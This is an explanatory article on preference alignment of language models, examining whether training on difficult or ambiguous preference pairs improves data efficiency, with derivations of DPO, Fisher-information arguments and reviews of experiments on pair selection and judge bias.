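# Whether training on difficult or ambiguous examples improves data efficiency in preference alignment

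## What is preference alignment, and what makes an example difficult or ambiguous?

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a large language model, in which developers steer the model with comparisons between responses. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which leaves it able to imitate bad writing about as readily as good. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses without seeing worse ones next to them. Preference alignment trains the model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen (better) and one as rejected (worse). Sometimes a person marks the responses, but often another language model does so by scoring both.

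People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one, which is a large part of why preference alignment caught on. But collecting pairs of answers and training on them still costs money, and public datasets now contain hundreds of thousands of pairs. Researchers have therefore asked whether models learn more from some pairs than others, particularly difficult or ambiguous ones. However, they define "difficult" in at least five ways, and a pair can meet any of these definitions for unrelated reasons.

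### From a comparison to a training loss

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

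where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. The model also gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent a rater who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A (a form of inconsistency that researchers look for in models).

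A reward model is a network that learns such scores from preference pairs. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. This raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from a reference model, which is normally the language model after SFT.

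Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. For any reward function $r$, the language model that best trades off reward against drift has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on drift. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But the equation can run backwards, from the language model to the reward:

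$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so the term that nobody could compute cancels. What remains is the implicit reward gap,

$$\Delta = \beta\,\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big), \qquad u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

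with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $u(y)$ for the rise in a response's log-probability over the reference model. The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$. In words, the gap measures how much more training has raised the chosen response, relative to where it started, than it has raised the rejected one.

For a pair with a gap of 2, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. The model already orders the pair correctly with some confidence, so further training on it can reduce the loss only slightly. With a gap of 0, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being the preferred one, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With a gap of −2, the model gives the wrong response an 88% chance of being the preferred one, and the loss is about 2.13.

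At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are normally the same model, so every pair has a gap of exactly 0 and a loss of 0.69, however easy or hard it is to judge. The gap can indicate a pair's difficulty only after some model has trained on preference data, so several of the measures below need extra models and computing time.

### What counts as saving data

Claims about data efficiency in this field mix up three kinds of saving.

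Data efficiency can mean three kinds of saving. The first is in human labels, which matters when people do the comparing. Only a method that picks pairs before anyone has labelled them can reduce the number of labels needed. The second is in training examples, where the model trains on only a fraction of a fully labelled dataset. The third is in total computing time, which has to include the time spent deciding which examples to keep.

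Savings in training examples, labels and time differ widely in practice. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, train on 10% of the pairs in collections of 61,000 to 385,000. This saves no labels, since every pair was already labelled and the selection rule uses those labels. For one collection of 77,000 pairs, they report 83 minutes for scoring, selection and training, against 126 minutes for training on all of it. The 90% cut in examples therefore reduced time by 34%, excluding the time needed to train the scoring model, which they took ready-made.

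*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs using six extra models, each trained on half of the data, which amounts to three passes over the full collection before the main training run begins. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts that method's overhead at 20 minutes for 60,000 pairs, compared with about 40 minutes for an ordinary full training run on the same hardware. The 20 minutes probably covers only the scoring step, since training the six models would almost certainly take longer. The later paper's own measure has zero overhead because it reuses ratings that came with the data, though this figure leaves out what those ratings originally cost.

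Researchers often measure model performance with three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 contains 805 questions, and a language model judges whether the tested model's answer to each is better than that of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. It reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for a bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses different prompts and compares answers with those of an older GPT-4 version. RewardBench tests reward models. Its score is the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, across chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

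Scores on the first two depend heavily on the judge. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with plain DPO, Gao and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while Pang and colleagues, who used the newer GPT-4.1 as judge, report 9.4%. Both figures appear to come from the same released model. Comparisons within one paper can still be sound, but comparing win rates across papers is close to meaningless.

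### Five measures of difficulty

The cheapest measure is the explicit margin. If an outside rater or reward model gives the chosen response a score $s_w$ and the rejected one $s_l$, the margin is

$$M = s_w - s_l$$

and a small margin marks a difficult pair. Pang and colleagues use the ratings that language models had given to the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of about 61,000 pairs. At the easy end is a prompt that asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. The chosen response explains that animals have none and scores 10, while the rejected one gives the figure as around 100 and scores 2. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a margin below 1. The examples that they print from the very bottom of the ranking all have equal scores, which makes "chosen" and "rejected" close to arbitrary names for those pairs. The explicit margin also describes the rater and the two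 texts. It contains nothing about the model that is going to train on them.

The implicit reward gap is the quantity $\Delta$ above, computed with a language model that has already gone through DPO. Qi and colleagues compute it with an aligned Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters and the SFT model it was trained from, then use the selected pairs to train other models. (Their loss formula multiplies the gap by $\beta$ although the gap already contains it, but this doesn't change the ranking of pairs.) They rank pairs by the signed, not absolute, value of the gap, so the pairs they treat as most difficult are those with the most negative gaps, if there are any. In these pairs, the scoring model gives a higher implicit reward to the response labeled as worse. Pairs with gaps near zero, where the model barely favors either response, come after them.

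Validation loss is the measure of Gao and colleagues:

$$VL = -\log \sigma(\hat{\Delta})$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the implicit reward gap in a model that has never seen the pair. To get it, they split the collection in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and let each model score the half it did not train on. They repeat this with three different splits, so that every pair gets three losses, and take the mean. The held-out step matters, since a model that has trained on a pair may order it correctly just from having memorised it. There is no fixed cut-off for "difficult"; it is whatever lies above a chosen quantile.

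The loss in the formula falls steadily as the implicit reward gap rises, so if a single model computed both measures, ranking pairs from high to low validation loss would give the same order as ranking them from low to high reward gap. The rankings differ in practice because the scoring models differ. One measure uses a ready-made aligned model, while the other uses several models freshly trained on the same kind of data, starting from the model that the researchers want to align.

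The learned step looks at when a model gets a pair right. With $\Delta_t$ for the implicit reward gap after training step $t$,

$$LS = \min\{\, t_0 : \Delta_t > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > t_0 \,\}$$

which is the step after which the pair stays correctly ordered by at least a threshold $\delta$. Gao and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.4, equivalent to a probability of about 60% for the chosen response. A pair that the model gets right at step 50, loses at step 200 and recovers for good at step 600 has a learned step of 600. This requires a fresh evaluation after every update, which is too expensive for a whole collection, so they did it for 300 test pairs. Different runs learned those pairs in much the same order. The cheaper validation loss also turned out to be a good stand-in, with a rank correlation of over 0.92 with the learned step in each of four models (1 would mean an identical order).

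The last measure concerns prompts and not pairs. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, let a model answer a prompt $N$ times, score the answers with a reward model and take the average:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y_j)$$

A prompt is difficult if its answers have a low average score. Ten answers per prompt gave a stable estimate of this average. Difficulty is partly consistent across models; the difficulty rankings of prompts from Tulu and Llama had a correlation of about 0.68.

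This measure ranks prompts by average reward score, which assumes that scores are comparable across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry model doesn't guarantee that they are. Training a reward model on pairs only fixes the differences between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues point out that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. A score of 3 on a cookery question and a score of 3 on a proof therefore need not stand for equally good answers. Xiao and colleagues compared two reward models with different loss designs and different training data and found that they gave similar estimates of difficulty. That makes it unlikely that the ranking is an accident of one reward model, though both models could give unduly low scores to some kind of prompt.

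Evidence conflicts on whether different measures of difficulty agree. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, then compared the groups' explicit margins, using reward-model scores and, separately, GPT-4 ratings. Difficult pairs tended to have worse margins, but the groups overlapped so much that the margin was of little use as a predictor of difficulty. Pang and colleagues, however, report a clear relation between rating margin and validation loss. They call the correlation positive, which would literally mean that pairs with wider margins have higher loss, but they presumably mean that the two measures agree on which pairs are easy. Until this is settled, a result about difficult pairs under one measure may not hold under another.

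### Four reasons why a pair can look hard

Suppose a collection contains this prompt: "I have 10,000 euros in savings and owe 10,000 euros at 6 per cent a year, compounded yearly. If I pay nothing for seven years, how much will I owe? Should I clear the debt now or invest the money?" The correct amount owed is 15,036.30 euros. Here are four invented pairs for this prompt.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Why it looks hard |
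|---|---|---|---|
| A | You would owe 15,036.30 euros. Clearing the debt now is the safe option. | You would owe 15,036.30 euros. Clearing the debt now is the safer option. | The responses are nearly identical |
| B | You would still owe 10,000 euros, so there is no hurry. | You would owe 15,036.30 euros, so clear the debt now. | The label is wrong |
| C | You would owe 15,036.30 euros. Clear the debt now. | You would owe 15,063.30 euros. Clear the debt now. | The model cannot do the sum |
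| D | You would owe 15,036.30 euros. Clear the debt: a certain saving of 6 per cent beats a hope of more. | You would owe 15,036.30 euros. Invest: over seven years shares may well earn more, if you can live with the risk. | Informed people disagree |

Only pair D is strictly ambiguous, meaning that no label is plainly correct because values conflict or the request has several readings. Pair C has a right answer that anyone can check with a calculator. Pair B also has a right answer, but its label marks the wrong response as preferred. In pair A, it hardly matters which response is preferred.

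Suppose a small model that cannot work out compound interest is given these pairs after some DPO training on other data. The gap will be near 0 on A, because the two texts share almost every word, and on C, because the model treats the two sums as similar strings of digits. On D it may also be near 0, or well to one side if the other training data happened to favour cautious financial advice. On B the gap will be negative if the model has learned even roughly that debts grow. If that gap is −2, the validation loss on B is 2.13, compared with about 0.69 on A and C. The measure then ranks B, the mislabelled pair, as the hardest of the four and cannot distinguish A, the trivial pair, from C, the instructive one.

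With an explicit margin from a capable rater, A still scores near 0, but C now has a wide margin because this rater can do the sum. B's margin depends on whether the ratings produced the label. If the rater scores the responses independently of the label, the margin is negative, which reveals the error. In a collection like UltraFeedback, however, the labels come from the ratings. A rater who got the sum wrong would have given the wrong answer the higher score, and the pair would be recorded as easy, with a clearly positive margin. The mean reward cannot distinguish the four pairs because they share a prompt and therefore a single score.

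Real preference datasets contain all of this. One of the smallest-margin pairs that Pang and colleagues print consists of two responses that differ in one word, "into" versus "to", and both are rated 8. In another, the user asks how many "hand" there are on the carob tree. One response explains that trees have no hands, the other asks what the user meant, and both score 7. Which response is better depends on how one reads the question.

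The difficult examples in Gao and colleagues mostly involve labelling errors or missing skills. They ranked pairs from Argilla, a small and relatively clean dataset, by the validation loss of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Around the 60% mark, where performance starts to suffer, the labels were right but the tasks took real skill, such as adding an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the top of the ranking they found likely labelling errors. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation, and the rejected response supplies only that, while the chosen response also rambles about the scenery of the Inside Passage. They give three examples per level, which illustrate the kinds of difficulty but are too few to show how common each kind is.

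Gao and colleagues tested whether labelling errors explain the trouble with difficult pairs. They reversed the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest validation loss and trained the Mistral model again. Performance did not recover, and they concluded that wrong labels are not the main cause. The result rules out that most of the difficult pairs are mislabelled, but a mislabelled minority could still be doing harm. If a quarter of those pairs had wrong labels, reversing all of them would correct that quarter and make the other three quarters wrong.

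*Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives the most detailed account of conflicts of value and taste. It categorised the causes of disagreement between raters in 100 examples from each of two data sets. Raters differed over format, meaning how a response should organise its material, and on some requests the choice depended on personal taste. They also often disagreed about refusals, both whether the model should have declined at all and which of two refusals was better. Most of these disagreements would remain even if the raters were more careful.

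### Uncertainty that more data removes, and uncertainty that it does not

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that look the same to an observer. Reducible (or "epistemic") uncertainty comes from not having learned enough, and more data reduces it. Irreducible (or "aleatoric") uncertainty is inherent in what is being predicted and remains no matter how much data is collected.

When raters disagree, training cannot reduce the average DPO loss to zero. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer the first response in a pair and 20% the second. The best possible prediction is then 0.8, which gives an average loss of about 0.50 over many raters. A model that has learned nothing yet predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69, so training can lower its loss by at most 0.19. If the raters split evenly, 0.69 is the lowest possible average loss, and a model with that loss has nothing left to learn from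 the pair. On pair C, where every competent rater agrees, training can reduce the same loss to zero. A measure based only on the model's loss or its gap cannot distinguish these cases.

Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of how much raters disagree, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement. For the 80/20 pair, the estimate of the 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points with ten raters and about 1.3 with a thousand.

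The four pairs differ in whether their uncertainty can be reduced, and in what would reduce it. Pair A's uncertainty is irreducible and harmless. For pair B, a few more raters would outvote an accidental wrong click, but they would not correct an error that raters share, such as a bias toward long answers. Pair C's uncertainty is reducible in principle, but another hundred labels on the pair would not help a model that cannot multiply. The model needs practice on easier arithmetic, or more capacity. For pair D, more labels would only measure how raters split. Different information could reduce that split, such as whether this user has an emergency fund and can tolerate market falls without losing sleep.

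Research on annotation makes a similar point. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement among raters by source: the data (unclear or poor text), the task (vague instructions, a confusing interface) and the annotators (background, preferences, plain mistakes). It also separates systematic from random variation, and a model could learn only the systematic part. In pair D, for example, if the people who want to invest are mostly young and those who want to clear the debt are mostly near retirement, a model given a person's age can predict which option they are likely to prefer. Some of the disagreement that looked irreducible would then be due to missing context.

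Standard preference alignment tools discard information about how raters disagree. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a single score, so an even split between two groups with strong, opposing views produces a reward difference of 0, just as indifference among all raters would. The usual data format loses even more because a preference pair records only the winner, so a six-to-four vote among ten raters looks the same as a unanimous one. Some publishers also remove disputed examples. *Diverging Preferences* reports that the public release of HelpSteer2, one of the data sets it examined, leaves out samples on which raters strongly disagreed.

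## Why might a hard example teach more than an easy one?

A model learns from a preference pair through the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that lowers the loss on that pair fastest. One way to compare what pairs teach is to compare their gradients. Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO gradient for a single pair as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

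Following the bracketed part makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on the implicit reward gap. At a gap of 4 the weight is 0.02, at 2 it is 0.12, at 0 it is 0.5 and at −2 it is 0.88. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap therefore barely change the model. The weight seems to matter, since Rafailov and colleagues saw the model degenerate when they trained without it.

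### The argument from the gradient

Qi and colleagues use this weight to argue for training on small-gap pairs. A pair with a gap of 0 gets about 28 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 4, so a model should learn more from a small training set if it consists of small-gap pairs. They also argue from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. Entropy peaks when the model gives each response a 50% chance, which also happens at a gap of 0.

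This works only if no gap is negative. The weight keeps rising towards 1 as the gap becomes more negative, rather than peaking at 0. Qi and colleagues set negative gaps aside as "undesirable", yet their ranking puts any such pairs first. Entropy doesn't justify ranking these pairs first either, since it is as low at a gap of −4 as at a gap of 4.

Some of these inverted pairs will usefully correct the model, and others will be mislabeled. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy, and they warn that DPO may amplify the harm because it gives the most weight to pairs where model and label disagree most. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives some support to this concern. Its method reduces the weight of only those pairs whose labels disagree with the model. In a test with 10–30% of labels deliberately reversed,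 the reductions fell mainly on the reversed pairs.

Randomly reversed labels are probably easier to catch than real errors, and when raters disagree about a pair, it is hard to tell whether its label is wrong. Liang and colleagues calculate how well trained a model must be for its DPO loss to reliably separate right labels from wrong ones. If 30% of labels are reversed and raters agree only 60% of the time, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values. A half-trained model is unlikely to be that close.

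The argument also has a timing problem. Every gap starts at 0, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Later weights depend on the model being trained, but Qi and colleagues take their gaps from a ready-made Llama model. A small gap in that model does not determine the weight a pair will get in the 8-billion- and 2-billion-parameter models they train.

They argue that pairs that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for others. Consistent with this, subsets selected by three different scoring models produced about equally good reward models, but comparing the scoring models' rankings would test the claim more directly. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead uses the gap in the model being trained to judge whether a label is right, reversed or uninformative. It starts with a period of ordinary DPO because early gaps are too weak to judge by.

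DPO also does some of this selection automatically, giving an easy pair less weight in training as the gap between its two responses grows. Removing the pair beforehand saves computing time, which may be a good reason to do it, but it doesn't make the remaining pairs more instructive.

Finally, a large gradient isn't always a useful one. Suppose a share $q$ of raters prefers the first of two responses, and the model currently gives that response a probability $p$ of winning. A label in favour of the first response pushes the model towards it with weight $1-p$, while a label in favour of the second pushes back with weight $p$. The average push is

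$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p$$

When $p$ is 0.5, each label updates the model with a weight of 0.5. If 95% of raters prefer the first response, the updates average 0.45 toward that response. If raters split evenly, the updates cancel out. An example with a small gap therefore teaches the model a lot only when raters agree much more than the model predicts.

### How much one comparison reveals

When annotators split evenly on a pair, their labels can still be useful, because the split is a fact about what people value. Fisher information, a standard quantity in statistics, measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies it to reward models.

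Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = v \cdot \phi(x,y)$. For financial advice, one feature might be how safe the advice is and another how much money it could make. The vector $v$ then holds the weight that raters put on each. If $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(v \cdot z)$. Let $h$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is

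$$\ell(v) = h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$$

Differentiating with respect to $v$ gives $(h-p)\,z$, and differentiating again gives $-p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. The Fisher information is the second derivative with its sign reversed:

$$I = p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

Here $zz^\top$ is a matrix built from the feature differences, with their squares on the diagonal. For independent labels, the total information is the sum of the information from each label. With many labels, the inverse of this total is approximately the covariance of the estimated weights, so more information gives a more precise estimate.

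A useful comparison therefore needs an uncertain outcome, which makes $p(1-p)$ large, and responses that differ substantially, which makes $zz^\top$ large. Shen and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is. To see why the second requirement matters too, suppose that raters value the two features equally, with $v = (1,1)$.

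| Pair | Feature difference $z$ | Reward difference | Win probability $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Trace of $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: better on both features | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| Near-duplicate | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Trade-off: better on one, worse on the other | (2, −2) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, roughly measures total information. By this measure, one label on the trade-off pair carries as much information as about 14 labels on the easy pair or 400 on the near-duplicate pair. But the trade-off and near-duplicate pairs have the same reward difference and win probability, so a selection rule based on reward difference cannot distinguish them. Ambiguity from a conflict of values is far more informative than ambiguity from near-identical responses, which is close to worthless.

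That doesn't mean a dataset should consist of trade-offs alone. The trade-off's information matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which describes only the difference between the two weights. Weights of $(1,1)$ and $(-5,-5)$ both predict an even split on this pair, so no number of such labels could reveal whether raters like safety and profit or hate both. The easy pair does carry that information, if not much of it. This is why Shen and colleagues score a whole set of pairs by the determinant of its total information, which is zero if the set leaves some combination of weights unmeasured.

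A pair with a clear favorite can teach more than a toss-up. Suppose one response is better on both features by the same amount. The pair is most informative at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. At a difference of 0, the responses have identical features, so comparing them teaches nothing. At a difference of 4, the outcome is too predictable. Shen and colleagues also recommend moderate reward differences.

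How informative a pair is also depends on what the reward model has already learned. In practice, nobody knows the true $p$, so developers use the current model's estimate. A model that starts with $v = (0,0)$ predicts 50% for every pair, so the easy pair and the trade-off both have a trace of 2.0. The easy pair becomes uninformative only after the model has learned to predict its label confidently.

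*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives similar advice based on a different argument. It derives an upper bound on the error in an estimated reward difference. The bound has $p(1-p)$ in its denominator, so it becomes loose for lopsided pairs. The paper therefore recommends comparing responses that are relatively close in reward.

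The calculation assumes that the features are known and that the reward is linear in them. Shen and colleagues approximate this by using the last hidden layer of a neural reward model as the features, and acknowledge that the approach depends on good features. The calculation also assumes that all raters share one $v$. If two groups have opposing values, the model learns an average that describes neither group.

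### The case for clear differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for the opposite selection. They start from the fact that most preference datasets contain one label per pair. If a share $p$ of raters would prefer the first response, the ideal loss would mix the two possible labels in proportion:

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

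Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the reward model's scores. Training on a single label for the first response uses $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ instead. The two losses differ by $(1-p)\Delta$, so the mean squared error is the average of $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$. Lin and colleagues rewrite this as

$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (\mathrm{E}[p] - 1)^2\big] \times \mathrm{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The first factor shrinks when $p$ is high on average and varies little. They conclude that developers should train on pairs with large and consistent reward differences.

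The rewriting is flawed because it replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, which is valid only if $(1-p)^2$ and $\Delta^2$ are uncorrelated. Lin and colleagues estimate $p$ as $\sigma(\Delta)$, so the two are closely related. If $\sigma(\Delta)$ is substituted for $p$ in $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$, the error is 0 at a difference of 0, peaks at 0.078 at about 1.3, and falls to 0.005 at 4. On this calculation, very close pairs and very clear pairs both produce little error, and pairs in between produce the most.

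Their intuition that one label represents the raters best when nearly all of them would give it holds up better for gradients. A single label for the first response pushes the model with weight $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, whereas the average over all raters is $p-\sigma(\Delta)$. The difference is $1-p$, which is 0.5 when raters split evenly and 0.02 when 98% of them prefer that response.

The Fisher argument already accounts for both the noise in the labels and how much their probabilities shift when the weights change. Suppose the true weight on safety rises from 1 to 1.1. The win probability of the trade-off pair moves from 50% to 55%, while that of the easy pair moves from 98.2% to 98.5%. Labels on the trade-off pair are nearly 4 times as noisy, measured by their standard deviation, but their win probability shifts about 15 times as much. If disagreement really follows the Bradley-Terry model,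 each trade-off label still gives more information about the safety weight.

Lin and colleagues have evidence on whether real labels behave like this. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a collection of about 160,000 human comparisons of how helpful or harmless responses are. They then ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between the scores the model gave the two responses, and asked GPT-4 to judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. In the fifth with the smallest differences, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs, and it agreed with the original labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest differences, it gave the same answer every time on over half the pairs and agreed with 83% of the labels.

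Some of that contrast may be circular, because the reward model had trained on these same pairs and could have widened the differences while fitting their labels. GPT-4's unanimity doesn't have this problem. It is also hard to explain agreement below 50% on close pairs by subtlety alone. Many of these labels may be arbitrary, or GPT-4 and the human raters may favour different things.

Lin and colleagues then trained reward models on the 40–90% of pairs with the largest differences and used these models for reinforcement learning. They also ran a version with DPO. They used random subsets as a control. The table gives the share of 512 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response. The share of pairs kept is in brackets.

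| Model and training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-difference subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Large-difference subsets beat random ones by 6 to 11 percentage points. Each subset score is the best from several subset sizes, which gives the subsets an advantage over the single run on all pairs. Mistral's random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, with no obvious explanation except luck. With 512 prompts, sampling error alone is about 2 points either way. Even so, large-difference subsets did best in all four rows, and the random subsets had the same advantage of picking the best size.

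When Lin and colleagues selected pairs from the bottom of the ranking, starting with the smallest differences, reward-model accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. But when they selected from the top, win rates also tended to drop once they kept less than about 50–60% of the data. They suspect that models learn an oversimplified preference from very clear pairs, as the Fisher calculation would predict for a dataset without trade-offs.

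Because the filter uses the absolute difference, it keeps pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one. Qi and colleagues would rank these pairs as the most difficult. The two selection rules are therefore not exact opposites, since both keep these pairs whether or not the labels are correct.

### Close pairs and biased judges

The Fisher argument assumes that raters' mistakes are random. Random mistakes average out as labels accumulate, but systematic biases do not, and they affect labels most when two responses are close in quality.

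Suppose that a judge adds 1 to the reward of whichever response is longer. If the better response is shorter and its reward was 4 higher before this bonus, its chance of winning drops from 98% to 95%. If the two responses are equally good, the longer one's chance rises from 50% to 73%. Now suppose that the judge values safety and profit equally, but the safer advice is longer in every trade-off between them. The judge will prefer the safer advice 73% of the time, and a reward model without a separate feature for length will learn a weight for safety that is 0.5 higher than its weight for profit. More labels of this kind will make the model more certain without correcting the error.

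Language models that act as judges show such biases on close pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested several judges on pairs of similar answers, made by sampling GPT-3.5 twice on each question. All of them showed a strong position bias, and most favoured whichever answer came first. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that the strength of position bias varies with the difference in quality between the answers. Developers can cancel much of this bias by showing each pair in both orders. A bias towards longer answers is harder to remove, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

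*AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers. On pairs that people had rated as ties, every model preferred the longer answer. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of systems still correlated above 0.9 with the reference ranking, partly because ties made up only about 20% of the data. Selecting for close pairs would remove this protection by raising the share of ties.

Correcting the bias may use up the labels that selection was meant to save. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines 419 pairs with human verdicts, including some in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. On those, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer far more often than people did. Adjusting for length and format recovered the human verdicts, but fitting the adjustment required human labels. Simply balancing length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people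 wanted the longer response, according to work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

Close comparisons do harm mostly when the label must name a winner. If the winner was chosen for its length, for example, the model learns that length matters, but recording the same pair as a tie can teach it that length doesn't. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes methods that train on neutral or tied comparisons to weaken a model's reliance on misleading features like this.

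### Learning a reward and improving a model

Fisher information measures how accurately a reward model can recover what raters value, but developers usually want a language model that gives better responses. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats these as separate questions, and a pair that is good for one can be poor for the other.

If one answer to a prompt is both the safest and the most profitable, a model will choose it whatever positive weights it gives to safety and profit. Knowing the exact trade-off helps only on prompts where no answer is best on both. Shen and colleagues note that comparing the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards can make sense if the aim is to find good responses, even though such comparisons reveal less about the reward function as a whole. They test how well reward models rank responses and pick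 the best of 500, but do not train a language model on the resulting rewards.

With DPO, each preference pair provides both evidence about the reward and text for the model to favour or avoid. Two poor answers that involve a real trade-off may reveal a lot about what raters value, but neither gives the model a good answer to copy. A clear pair with an excellent chosen response might improve the model more, even if it reveals less about those values.

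Lin and colleagues trained reward models on random and large-difference subsets of the data. The reward models had similar accuracy on test pairs, but the Llama 2 language models trained with them had quite different win rates. The reward models trained on large differences were more confident, giving the two responses in a pair scores that were further apart. Reinforcement learning uses the size of these differences as well as their order, and it weighs them against a penalty on drift from the starting model. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore come from optimizing more strongly for the reward, rather than from a reward model that better captures what people prefer. Rescaling the scores to a common spread before reinforcement learning would separate the two explanations.

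## Do models learn more from hard pairs or from easy pairs?

Most experiments favour easy pairs. The main evidence for hard pairs comes from Qi and colleagues, who found that training on their selected pairs gave a win rate about 1 percentage point higher than training on randomly chosen ones. Other researchers report larger gains from removing hard pairs or hard prompts, although several also found that training on only the easiest material was a mistake.

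Any claim that models learn more from hard pairs or from easy pairs needs a comparison with a random subset of the same size, because public preference collections are often larger than they need to be. If a random tenth of a collection trains a model as well as the whole does, then a selected tenth that matches the whole doesn't show that the selection helped.

### Training on the hardest tenth

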